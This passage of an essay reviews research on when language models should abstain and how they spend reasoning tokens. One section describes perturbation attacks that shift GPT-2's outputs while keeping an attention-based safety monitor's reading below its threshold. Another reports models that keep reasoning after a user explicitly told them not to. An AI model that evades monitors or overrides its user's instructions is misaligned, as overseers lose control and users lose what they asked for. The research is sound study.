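| 0.94 | 0.68 | 10.6 | 16 |
| 0.996 | 0.96 | 23.8 | 25 |

If every check uses the same resources, each bit of information therefore takes more resources as the agent becomes surer. To obtain Shannon's cost, Morris and Strack must assume that observations use fewer resources as the agent becomes surer, in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*). An observation at a confidence of 0.99 would then use about 4% of the resources it uses at 0.5. They think this assumption might describe mental effort in some cases, but find it less natural for gathering physical evidence. A developer who pays the same for every token is closer to the case where every check uses the same resources, if each token adds about as much evidence as the last.

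*Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time* (Hébert and Woodford, 2019) lets the agent choose at each moment what kind of evidence to gather. The agent's beliefs can change only so fast, and it is penalized for delay. It makes each choice with the same probability as in a one-shot rational inattention problem with a suitable information cost, which can be Shannon's. Someone who sees only a model's choices can therefore use the simpler one-shot theory.

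This equivalence holds both for agents whose confidence drifts gradually and for agents whose confidence jumps. The two kinds of agent can be right equally often and still differ in how long they take. To find out whether a language model reaches answers gradually or through sudden insights, a researcher would therefore need to measure the length of its reasoning as well as its accuracy.

### Objections to Shannon's cost

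The best-known objection to Shannon's cost comes from experiments in which people judge whether a display contains more balls of one colour or another. A 51–49 split is much harder to judge than a 90–10 split. But if either colour is equally likely to be the more common one, learning the answer removes one bit of uncertainty in both cases, so Shannon's cost is the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept the point. They say that entropy doesn't fit when people have to count, but would fit better if they could ask somebody which colour was more common, because asking is equally easy in both cases.

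They also describe an experiment in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place. Under Shannon's cost, the error rate should not depend on how unusual the place was. The entropy formula assumes that people can choose any signal they like, which someone scanning a screen cannot do. Sims illustrates the same limitation with an oil prospector, who must pay for a whole test well whatever it reveals.

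Several alternatives to Shannon's cost make similar possibilities harder to tell apart. These include the version of the fixed-price cost that Morris and Strack derive for more than two possibilities, and the "neighborhood-based" costs that Hébert and Woodford discuss and think match the experiments better. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz propose another family of costs with a constant marginal cost, so running the same independent test twice costs twice as much as running it once. Under Shannon's cost, the second test costs less than the first because less uncertainty remains.

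Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark that is easy to work with. Many broad predictions, such as that agents learn more about what matters more to them, would still hold with a different formula, but the numbers in the worked case above would change. The fixed-price cost, for instance, would change both the accuracy and the point at which abstaining becomes the better choice.

### Does the theory apply to language models?

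A developer cannot get λ by converting the price of a token, because the number of tokens needed per bit depends on the question. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, but a model may generate thousands of reasoning tokens to find it. For example, checking whether some 20-digit number is prime can take far more work than checking whether 91 is, though both answers contain at most one bit.

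Mathematics raises a deeper difficulty because the statement of a problem already determines its answer. In Shannon's theory, an agent that knows the problem and the rules of arithmetic has no uncertainty about whether 1,003 is prime, so working out that it equals 17 × 59 provides no information. Rational inattention applies more naturally to tool calls, which can bring in new facts, although a search with a flat fee costs the same however much it reveals, while the theory usually assumes that cost rises with the information gained.

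The usual reply is to measure the actual reasoner's uncertainty instead of an ideal reasoner's. A model may be 60% confident that 1,003 is prime before doing any work and nearly certain that it isn't afterwards. Over a large set of problems, we can measure how well the model's conclusions predict the right answers after 100 tokens of reasoning and after 1,000, and treat the improvement as information gained. The previous section used the same idea when it treated search in chess as a kind of observation. Maćkowiak and colleagues only suggest that the theory might serve as a model of "directed thinking", in which the signals form inside the agent's own mind.

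This reply makes the quantities meaningful, but it doesn't establish that models obey the theory. The results above require that an agent can't predict whether its confidence will rise or fall. A model that grows more confident the longer it writes, whether or not it is right, violates this requirement. The Shannon formula also assumes that an agent can freely choose what to learn, and that the effort of learning it depends only on the number of bits. A model working on a proof can't directly learn the one bit that would settle whether the theorem is true, because it has to work through the steps, much like a person counting balls.

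The regress objection from the previous section applies here too, because choosing what to attend to also takes effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory describes repeated decisions, for which people have already learned a good strategy. A language model gets plenty of repetition in training, so this defence is reasonable for common kinds of question. It is weaker for unfamiliar questions, where Maćkowiak and colleagues also expect the theory to fit people less well.

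Caplin and Dean's tests avoid some of these problems because they assume neither Shannon's formula nor a conversion from tokens to bits. A researcher can vary the payoffs stated in a prompt and check whether the model's answers could result from some consistent information cost.

### Fitting information costs to four commercial models

Zhao and Abdi (2026) apply the theory to content moderation in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, a student-workshop paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They took 400 online comments, half of them hate speech, and scrambled letters in a growing share of the words, from none to all in eleven steps. They asked two OpenAI models and two Google models to label each comment as hate speech or not.

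In their model, the scrambling hides some of the hate speech, and the language model is rationally inattentive to what remains visible. They fitted all the accuracy figures at once to estimate one λ for each language model and two numbers that describe the scrambling. They then repeated this with 1,000 comments and three mixtures of scrambling. The table compares the estimates for the mixture that both rounds used.

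| Model | λ with 400 comments | λ with 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Zhao and Abdi conclude that λ is a fairly stable property of each model because it changed little between mixtures in the larger sample, ranging from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. But the estimate for GPT-5.2 fell by almost half between the two samples, and the two OpenAI models swapped order.

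They also report that the fitted curves closely match the observed accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with their numbers for GPT-5.2. With the estimates from the first sample, their formula gives an accuracy of 83% on clean text and 72% with half the words scrambled, but the model scored 88.5% and 83.5%.

The λ in this study is not a penalty on computation, because the number of tokens does not enter the calculation. The method identifies only the ratio of the reward to λ, and the study sets the reward to 1 for every model. On clean text, the study's formula is the same as the two-answer one above, so a lower λ just means higher accuracy.

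All four models passed the test of whether they acted sensibly on what they had learned. On clean text, for example, GPT-5.2 correctly let through 88% of the harmless comments, and the test required at least 70%. The reward never changed, so the researchers did not run the attention test, and the results don't show whether these models would take more care if errors mattered more. The way comments were batched may also have raised the scores. The researchers found that one hateful comment could make a model more likely to label the others in its batch as hateful. To reduce this effect, they grouped comments with the same true label, but any influence from the rest of the batch would then tend to make a model's labels more accurate.

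### A safety measure based on attention

When a language model generates a token, a step called attention assigns a weight to each earlier token, using a formula with the same exponential form as the logit rule. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (Nguyen and Zhu, 2026) uses this resemblance to build a monitor that gives a low reading when each part of the attention mechanism concentrates on one token and a higher one when the weights are spread out. The paper then examines how far an attacker could shift the model's output by slightly altering the numbers that represent the input, while keeping the monitor's reading below a threshold.

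They tried it on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, two small and old models, which had to complete sentences such as "The [subject] [verb] [preposition] the [object] because it is" with an adjective. Several attacks on GPT-2 changed the output a lot while staying near or below the threshold. One changed the predicted adjective for a laboratory from "open" to "closed". Many of the most damaging attacks on GPT-Neo-125M produced higher readings, which would make them easier to notice.

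The measure may be useful for comparing how vulnerable models are to such attacks, but its link to rational inattention is weak. The same exponential formula solves many problems that reward spreading weight across options. The attention version has no unknown state to learn about and no penalty for learning, so the shared formula doesn't show that a model weighs the benefit of information against such a penalty. Nguyen and Zhu leave it to further experiments to determine whether a low reading reflects better reasoning.

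## When is it better to abstain, and does longer thinking help?

In the previous section's yes-or-no example, whether an agent should abstain depended on the value of abstaining. The rule is simpler for a system that has finished thinking. It comes from work on machines that recognise printed characters, which can reject an unclear character instead of guessing. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should reject a character, and in a 1970 paper showed how errors fall as rejections rise.

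### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −*k* and abstaining *r*. Answering with confidence *p* has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. This is at least *r* when

*p ≥ (r + k)/(1 + k)*

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold.

| Situation | *k* | *r* | Answer if confidence is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with no penalty for errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
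| Moderate penalty | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the quiz, a guess can't lose anything, so the system should never abstain. Many AI tests use this scoring and so reward guessing.

Answering below the confidence threshold and abstaining above it both lower the expected score. With the moderate penalty, answering at a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.5 less on average than abstaining, and abstaining at 0.9 scores 0.7 less than answering would on average.

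### Who receives the question

The abstention payoff, *r*, depends on what happens after the system declines. If the user must then act without any advice, *r* may be negative. With *k* = 2 and *r* = −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5.

If the system passes the question to someone who is right with probability *q*, and the handover costs *h*, then *r* = *q* − (1 − *q*)*k* − *h*. Putting this into the formula gives a threshold of

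*q − h/(1 + k)*

The system should therefore answer if its chance of being right is at least the recipient's chance minus a discount for the trouble of handing over. The discount shrinks as errors become more serious. If the recipient is an expert who is right 95% of the time, with *h* = 0.1 and *k* = 2, the threshold is 0.92.

The relevant *q* is the recipient's accuracy on the questions the system passes on, which are probably harder than average. If the expert gets only 70% of those right, *r* falls from 0.75 to 0, and handing over a question is worth no more than saying "I don't know". The risk is greater when the recipient is another language model, since models tend to fail on the same questions.

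### Abstaining now or after more work

A system below the threshold shouldn't answer yet, but it may still have reason to continue. Let *t* be the threshold, *u* the probability that further work will lift the system's confidence above it, and *p₊* the average confidence when that happens. By the earlier formula for the value of computation, working first and then choosing beats abstaining at once if

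*u × (1 + k) × (p₊ − t) > c*

where *c* is the cost of the work. Take a hard problem on which the system's confidence is only 0.2, but a long attempt has one chance in ten of raising it to 0.95. With *k* = 2 and *r* = 0, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 3 × 0.283 = 0.085 before costs. Another system might have a confidence of 0.6 and no prospect of getting above 0.65. It should abstain immediately, although it is three times as likely to be right.

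The system gains less from its own work on a question when it can hand the question to someone reliable. If the expert in the earlier example is available and right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.92 and the same long attempt is worth only 0.01.

### What longer reasoning does to accuracy and confidence

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested how longer reasoning affects accuracy and confidence. They ran two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems in AIME24, which come from a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. They varied the reasoning budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100, extending short reasoning with the "Wait" cue described earlier and forcing an answer at the limit. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The system gave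 the answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

With the threshold at 0, the models answered every question and got more right as the budget grew. At 0.95, they answered few questions on small budgets, but with very high accuracy. On larger budgets they answered more questions, though sometimes a smaller share of their answers were right. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence in its right answers rose with the budget, even as it found more of them.

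Selective accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right, leaving out the questions it abstains on. It can fall even when the system's total score rises. Suppose a system answers 3 of 30 problems after brief reasoning and gets all 3 right, but answers 15 after long reasoning and gets 13 right. Its selective accuracy falls from 100% to 87%. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, its total still rises from 3 to 11. If a wrong answer scores −20, the total falls from 3 to −27, and the system should have given only the three answers it was surest of.

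Jurayj and his co-authors scored DeepSeek-R1 and s1 with three penalties for wrong answers: 0 (Exam odds), −1 (Jeopardy odds) and −20 (High-Stakes odds). At Exam odds, the two models improved about equally with longer reasoning. At Jeopardy odds, a confidence threshold of 0.95 raised both models' scores well above what they got by always answering, and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than s1 at larger budgets. A test that counts only right answers would not have shown that difference. The paper doesn't present 0.95 as the optimum, and for a calibrated system the best threshold at Jeopardy odds is 0.5.

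Thirty problems are a small sample. The scores also don't penalize token use, so they show that longer reasoning can help a system decide whether to answer, but not when it should stop reasoning.

### Giving up partway through

In that experiment, the system used its whole budget before choosing whether to answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the system abstain at any token. They treat a response as a series of choices, one per token, in which a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Abstaining ends the response and earns *r*, the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model.

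The value of a partial response is the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues. Their rule is to abstain as soon as that value falls below *r*, the payoff for abstaining. The same rule applies to other payoffs after rescaling. For example, suppose a system gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. Adding 2 to each payoff and dividing by 3 gives 1, 2/3 and 0, so the system should abstain when its chance of finishing with the right answer falls below two thirds.

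Davidov and colleagues prove that, for a system that knows these values exactly, the rule never does worse than always answering, and does strictly better if the value can ever fall below *r*. They also prove that it does at least as well as deciding from the question alone. The same is true of deciding at one fixed point, such as the 100th token, provided that attempts whose value has fallen below *r* can't recover by then.

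Recovery matters because the rule compares *r* with the value of finishing the answer even if the approach fails, and ignores the chance to abstain later. Like the myopic rule described earlier, it can therefore stop too soon. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and an attempt is worth 0.4, but the next 100 tokens will show whether the approach works, changing the value to either 0.8 or 0 with equal probability. Abstaining now earns 0.5. Continuing, and abstaining only if the approach fails, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The paper's formula for the possible loss, which it calls the recovery surplus, gives 0.15 here. The authors also prove that the rule is the best of all abstention policies, but only for a model that already achieves the highest possible expected reward without abstaining.

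Their objective has no explicit penalty for using tokens. In the example, continuing would be better even if it took a million tokens, and the rule would never stop a promising attempt for being too long. A developer can raise *r* to save more computation, but *r* then has to represent both the quality of the fallback and the penalty for using tokens.

A real system has to estimate the values. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate them from the language model's internal state at each token. They tested it with two models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows each method's selective accuracy when it abstained on 90% of the problems.

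| Model | Always answering | Best method using the question alone | Best method deciding at token 100 | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that both models mostly solve, the dynamic rule reached 99% at the same abstention rate. Abstaining before starting saves the most tokens. The dynamic rule saved 63% to 86% as many when it abstained on a tenth of the problems, and 92% to 95% as many when it abstained on nine tenths.

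The payoffs determine whether 91% accuracy is a good result. Out of 100 OlympiadBench problems, Qwen with the dynamic rule answers 10 and gets about 9 right. If it always answers, it gets 43 right and 57 wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and both errors and abstentions score 0, always answering scores 43 and the dynamic rule 9. If a wrong answer scores −2 instead, always answering scores −71 and the dynamic rule 7. At −20, even the dynamic rule scores −9, and the system would do better to abstain on every problem or raise its threshold further.

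### Questions that have no answer

A better reasoner could have solved the mathematics problems in both experiments. If a question lacks essential information, however, no amount of reasoning can justify confidence above the threshold, so the system should abstain as soon as it detects that the information is missing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

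The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, and the rate was lower even in mathematics and science. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often as before in one mathematics dataset and less often in another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

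These findings are compatible with those of Jurayj and colleagues, who used an outside rule to decide from the model's probabilities whether to give its answer, whereas in AbstentionBench the model itself had to abstain in words. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but fail to abstain in their answers. Longer thinking may therefore give a model better information about whether to answer without making it act on that information.

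If so, a fairly small intervention might help. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention by adding instructions that described when to abstain, though the instructions did not solve the problem. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in newer open models, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. The researchers also analysed responses from 83 people to some of the questions. People took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did. The four models that the researchers later retrained averaged 1,261 tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions and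 1,055 on answerable ones. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but kept reasoning afterwards.

The researchers retrained these models with a reward that favored correct responses, including correct abstentions, and penalized reasoning after the model had noticed the gap. The models abstained more reliably and wrote 44% less reasoning, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. Rewarding correct responses without the penalty also improved abstention and changed the length of the reasoning little, so the shorter reasoning may not be why abstention improved.

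### The cost of abstaining too much

A model can avoid every error by never answering, so a low error rate alone doesn't show that it abstains well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models were usually right when they abstained, but training for caution can change that. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a right answer with 1, a fallback with *c* and an error with 0. (Their *c* is a payoff like *r*, not a cost.) With standard training methods, some of their models learned to always take the fallback.

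They developed a method that avoids this collapse and trained a small model to be as cautious as the prompt instructs. On AIME problems, wrong answers made up 79.1% of the total when the model was told always to attempt an answer, and 8.9% when it was given the most cautious instruction. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

This is a large improvement, but the model still answered too often for the payoffs it had trained on. The cautious instruction corresponded to a fallback worth 0.8, so the model should have answered only when it was at least 80% likely to be right. Based on the published figures, at most two thirds of its answers were right. Under those payoffs, it averaged no more than 0.76 per problem, while always abstaining would have averaged 0.8. If the fallback were worth 0.5, the same behavior would score higher than always abstaining.

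Caution doesn't always reduce the number of successes. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. When they gave a reward of 0.5 for surviving without finishing the board, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model rewarded only for winning won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. They suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to win.

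Abstention can also affect users in ways that a single payoff doesn't measure. Davidov and colleagues warn that people may assume a model always abstains when it is unsure, and check its answers less. A model that abstains more often for some groups of users also gives those groups worse service.

### How often current models abstain

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones equally and gives 0 for declining to answer, so the best confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 12% of questions and gave a partial answer or none on about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

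Raising effort from high to max helped only slightly. Fable 5.2's right answers rose from 77% to 79%, and its wrong answers stayed at about 12% or 13%. This is unsurprising for factual recall, because a model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out.

The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not right. It is about 57% for Fable 5.2 at max effort and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Both Gemini versions have net scores of 64 or below, so they answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. If one of them got 60% right, it would have been wrong on only 1.6% of questions, and would be a better choice than Fable 5.2 for anyone who counts a wrong answer as worse than −1.8. A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate if it rarely answers. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B,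 a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Some recent models have become more likely to answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on an earlier version of the test, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

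In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were right a little less than half the time. For a user who scores a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −2, each additional answer would lower the total by about half a point on average.

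## Do current models spend computation where it pays?

A rational system spends more computation on a question when more depends on the answer. In the earlier example of repeated checks, multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as dividing the penalty per check by five. At a penalty of 0.05, this would raise the average number of checks under the best rule from 3.6 to 14.1. But the system should drop a question that it has no real prospect of solving at any length its budget allows, however much a right answer would be worth.

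The choice gets harder when several questions share one budget, because tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others. Suppose a system has 6,000 tokens for four questions. The first takes 5,000 tokens to solve and is worth 3 points, while the other three each take 2,000 tokens and are worth 5 points. If the system works through them in order, it earns 3 points and has too few tokens left to solve another, whereas skipping the first question would earn it 15. This is a knapsack problem, and a good rule of thumb is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token.

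### One budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether language models do anything like this. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition problems, leaving out the hardest. They showed each model all the questions with their point values, set a single budget of reasoning tokens for the exam, and told the model to maximise its total score. The model could work on the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others. The researchers collected its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of the much larger DeepSeek-V4.

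The researchers split each model's reasoning at the question labels to estimate how many tokens it used on each question. They correlated this token count with the question's position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the questions by token count gives the same order as ranking them by the other quantity, −1 means it gives the reverse order, and 0 means the token count tended neither to rise nor to fall with the other quantity.

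| Questions in exam | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The models put less effort into later questions, and this drop was larger on longer exams. They mostly worked on questions in the order they appeared, with a correlation of about 0.68 between the two orders at every exam length. On 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions and no reasoning on 51%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on almost the same number of questions whether the exam had 10 (4.5 questions) or 20 (4.7 questions).

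Some of this behavior is rational. A model with too few tokens has to skip some questions, and if they all carry the same points and look equally hard, it loses nothing by taking them in order. Fan and colleagues interpret the weakening link between difficulty and token use as a sign that models get drawn into hard questions instead of deciding in advance to spend more tokens on them. But a good allocator would also spend fewer tokens on hard questions when tokens are scarce, so the difficulty column is weak evidence either way. The models also hardly responded to points, which is much harder to justify because the researchers assigned the points at random, from 1 to 15, and printed them next to each question.

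### Did the models pick the right questions?

To answer this, the researchers had each model attempt each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They divided the question's points by the tokens the model used, scoring wrong answers as zero. For the 10-question exams, they then compared the questions a model had worked on with the same number of questions offering the most points per token. The overlap was 59%, the same as random choice would have produced. The questions the model had worked on overlapped by 76% with those printed first.

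On average, 32% of the reasoning tokens in these exams went to questions that the same model got wrong even with the large budget. Some of that waste is unavoidable, because a model often can't predict that it will fail on a problem before attempting it. The ranking uses hindsight, so no real allocator could match the ideal list, but one that used the point values should have beaten chance.

Telling the models to plan their use of computation helped them spread it across questions. On 20-question exams, the open models covered 54% of the questions with this instruction, up from 40%. However, the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for these models. A hint that they could skip questions helped about half as much as the planning instruction, and a hint to recheck answers didn't help.

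The most revealing test gave the hardest questions the fewest points and printed them first, so it made sense to start from the back. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked largely from the front, and they scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower than when the same exams began with the easy, valuable questions. The three Qwen3 models, which are smaller, did better here than the paper's general conclusion suggests. They paid little attention to points elsewhere, but in this test they largely abandoned the printed order, and the largest of them tended to work from the back. On average, their scores barely differed between the two versions.

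To measure the effect of poor allocation, the researchers compared the shared budget with a baseline that divided the budget equally and posed each question in its own prompt. On 5-question exams, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher with the shared budget than with the equal split. On 20-question exams, they scored 5.0 points lower with the shared budget, and all seven models did worse. Separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions, so allocation may not explain the whole gap.

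The same pattern also appeared when models predicted the output of short Python functions. Four models worked through the problems in almost exactly the printed order (correlation 0.99), and their effort was almost unrelated to points. The budget was enough for only about three typical problems, so low coverage was inevitable.

### Adjusting to difficulty within one question

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tests whether models use computation economically even though their training didn't reward them for saving it. The task resembles finding which two of several switches control a lamp. The model receives a record of which switches were on in each trial and whether the lamp lit, along with the logical rule that connects the right pair to the lamp. The test set contains 3,000 generated puzzles, with 3 to 16 switches and ten different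 rules.

A solver can test each pair of switches against the whole record, or go through the trials one by one and strike out the pairs that each trial rules out. Testing pairs requires keeping only one pair in mind at a time. Striking out pairs can be much quicker, but the solver must track all the remaining pairs. With 16 switches there are 120 pairs. If the lamp lights only when both of its switches are on, and it lights in a trial with eight switches on, that trial cuts the list to 28.

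Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. They shifted less when the lamp lit only if exactly one of its two switches was on (the XOR rule), or only if both were in the same position. The Qwen models hardly used elimination with either rule. Hu and colleagues argue that this is also economical, because no single trial can rule out as many pairs under these rules. In the example above, 56 or 64 pairs would remain.

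That argument is incomplete. Under the first rule, a trial in which the lamp stays dark would leave 92 pairs, so if the switch settings are random, an average XOR trial rules out more pairs. Elimination is quick under the first rule mainly because the solver can start with the trials in which the lamp lit. The strategy labels are also imperfect. They came from another language model, which agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set.

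The reasoning also grew longer with more switches and more trials, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed almost perfectly accurate throughout. Length alone is weak evidence that a model uses computation efficiently, because a program doing long division also takes more steps on longer numbers without weighing whether they are worthwhile. Hu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning might reflect limits on how much a model can keep track of. The change of strategy is better evidence, and it would be stronger if the researchers had shown that each strategy used fewer tokens on the puzzles where the models preferred it.

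These results are compatible with the exam results. Within one question, the work so far shows what remains to be done, and training for right answers favours methods that reach them. Dividing a shared token budget among questions requires comparing how much the next thousand tokens would help on this question with how much they would help on another. Training on one problem at a time never requires a model to make that comparison.

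### Where extra reasoning stops paying

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured how additional reasoning affects accuracy. They used the same two 32-billion-parameter models as Jurayj and colleagues and controlled the length of reasoning in the same way, but went up to 16,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The last column gives R1's average gain per 500 additional tokens since the previous row.

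| Token budget | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B | R1's gain per 500 tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 2.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 0.9 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 0.9 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 0.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | −0.1 |

Whether extra tokens are worth buying depends on their price and the value of a right answer. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost one cent. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens costs two cents and raises R1's chance of a right answer by 8.7 percentage points, so it pays if a right answer is worth more than 23 cents. Going from 8,000 to 12,000 costs four cents and adds only 2 points, so a right answer has to be worth more than $2.

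The final decline is less certain than the flattening before it. One problem out of 60 is 1.7 percentage points, so R1's drop after 12,000 tokens is less than one problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, R1's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often R1 changed its answer as the budget grew. They report that beyond 12,000 tokens it corrected 24 wrong answers and changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers on a set of 60 problems, which contradicts the accuracy figures, so the counts don't show how common such reversals are. The researchers also read 80 of the reversals, and in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had reached the correct answer, 220, after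 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had rejected this as an overcount and answered 198.

On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, R1 did best with a budget of about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and about 7,500 on the hardest. When the researchers let it stop on its own, it wrote more than 8,000 tokens on 312 of the 560 AIME and MATH-500 problems. At least 252 of these must have been from MATH-500, so R1 often exceeded the budget that worked best on average even for the hardest level. Some of those problems may have needed the extra length.

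### Models that reason when told not to

If models don't limit their own reasoning well, a user might try to limit it for them. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Inertia* on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They turned thinking off, or down to the minimum where a model had no off switch, and checked whether the visible reply still contained reasoning. They then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

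| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, thinking off | With the instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% |

The last column shows models not following an instruction, since the instruction there is unambiguous. The switch in the middle column only turns off a separate stage of thinking, so a model can still show its working in the reply without violating it.

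Disobeying improved the answers. On the mathematics questions, the strict instruction lowered average accuracy by about 15 percentage points among the five models whose thinking the researchers could turn off completely. For four models, the researchers also started the reply themselves with "The answer is", and accuracy on these questions fell from 84% to 33%. A model that keeps reasoning here uses computation where it changes the answer, much as the models in the switch puzzles did. But it also overrides the user, who may have a good reason for wanting a short reply, such as using a program that can read only the answer.

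Lei and colleagues measured visible text only, so a short answer in their tests could still have involved hidden reasoning.

### Do stated penalties change behaviour?

A prompt can also specify the penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a prompt that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer, and instructs the model to maximise its expected reward. The model should then answer only if it is at least 99% confident, according to the threshold formula in the previous section.

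*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 points for ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models abstained about as rarely at a penalty of 100 as at small ones. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, so rising confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

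The losses were large on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. At penalties of 10 or more, the models' choices agreed with their stated confidence on only 12% to 62% of the questions. GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, where always abstaining scores 0. Applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence raised its average to −0.09.

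On this test, the models estimated their uncertainty poorly and also failed to act on those estimates. Even with the correct threshold, all ten scored below zero because their confidence was far too high. Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points. The results therefore only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often estimate their uncertainty well but don't act on it.

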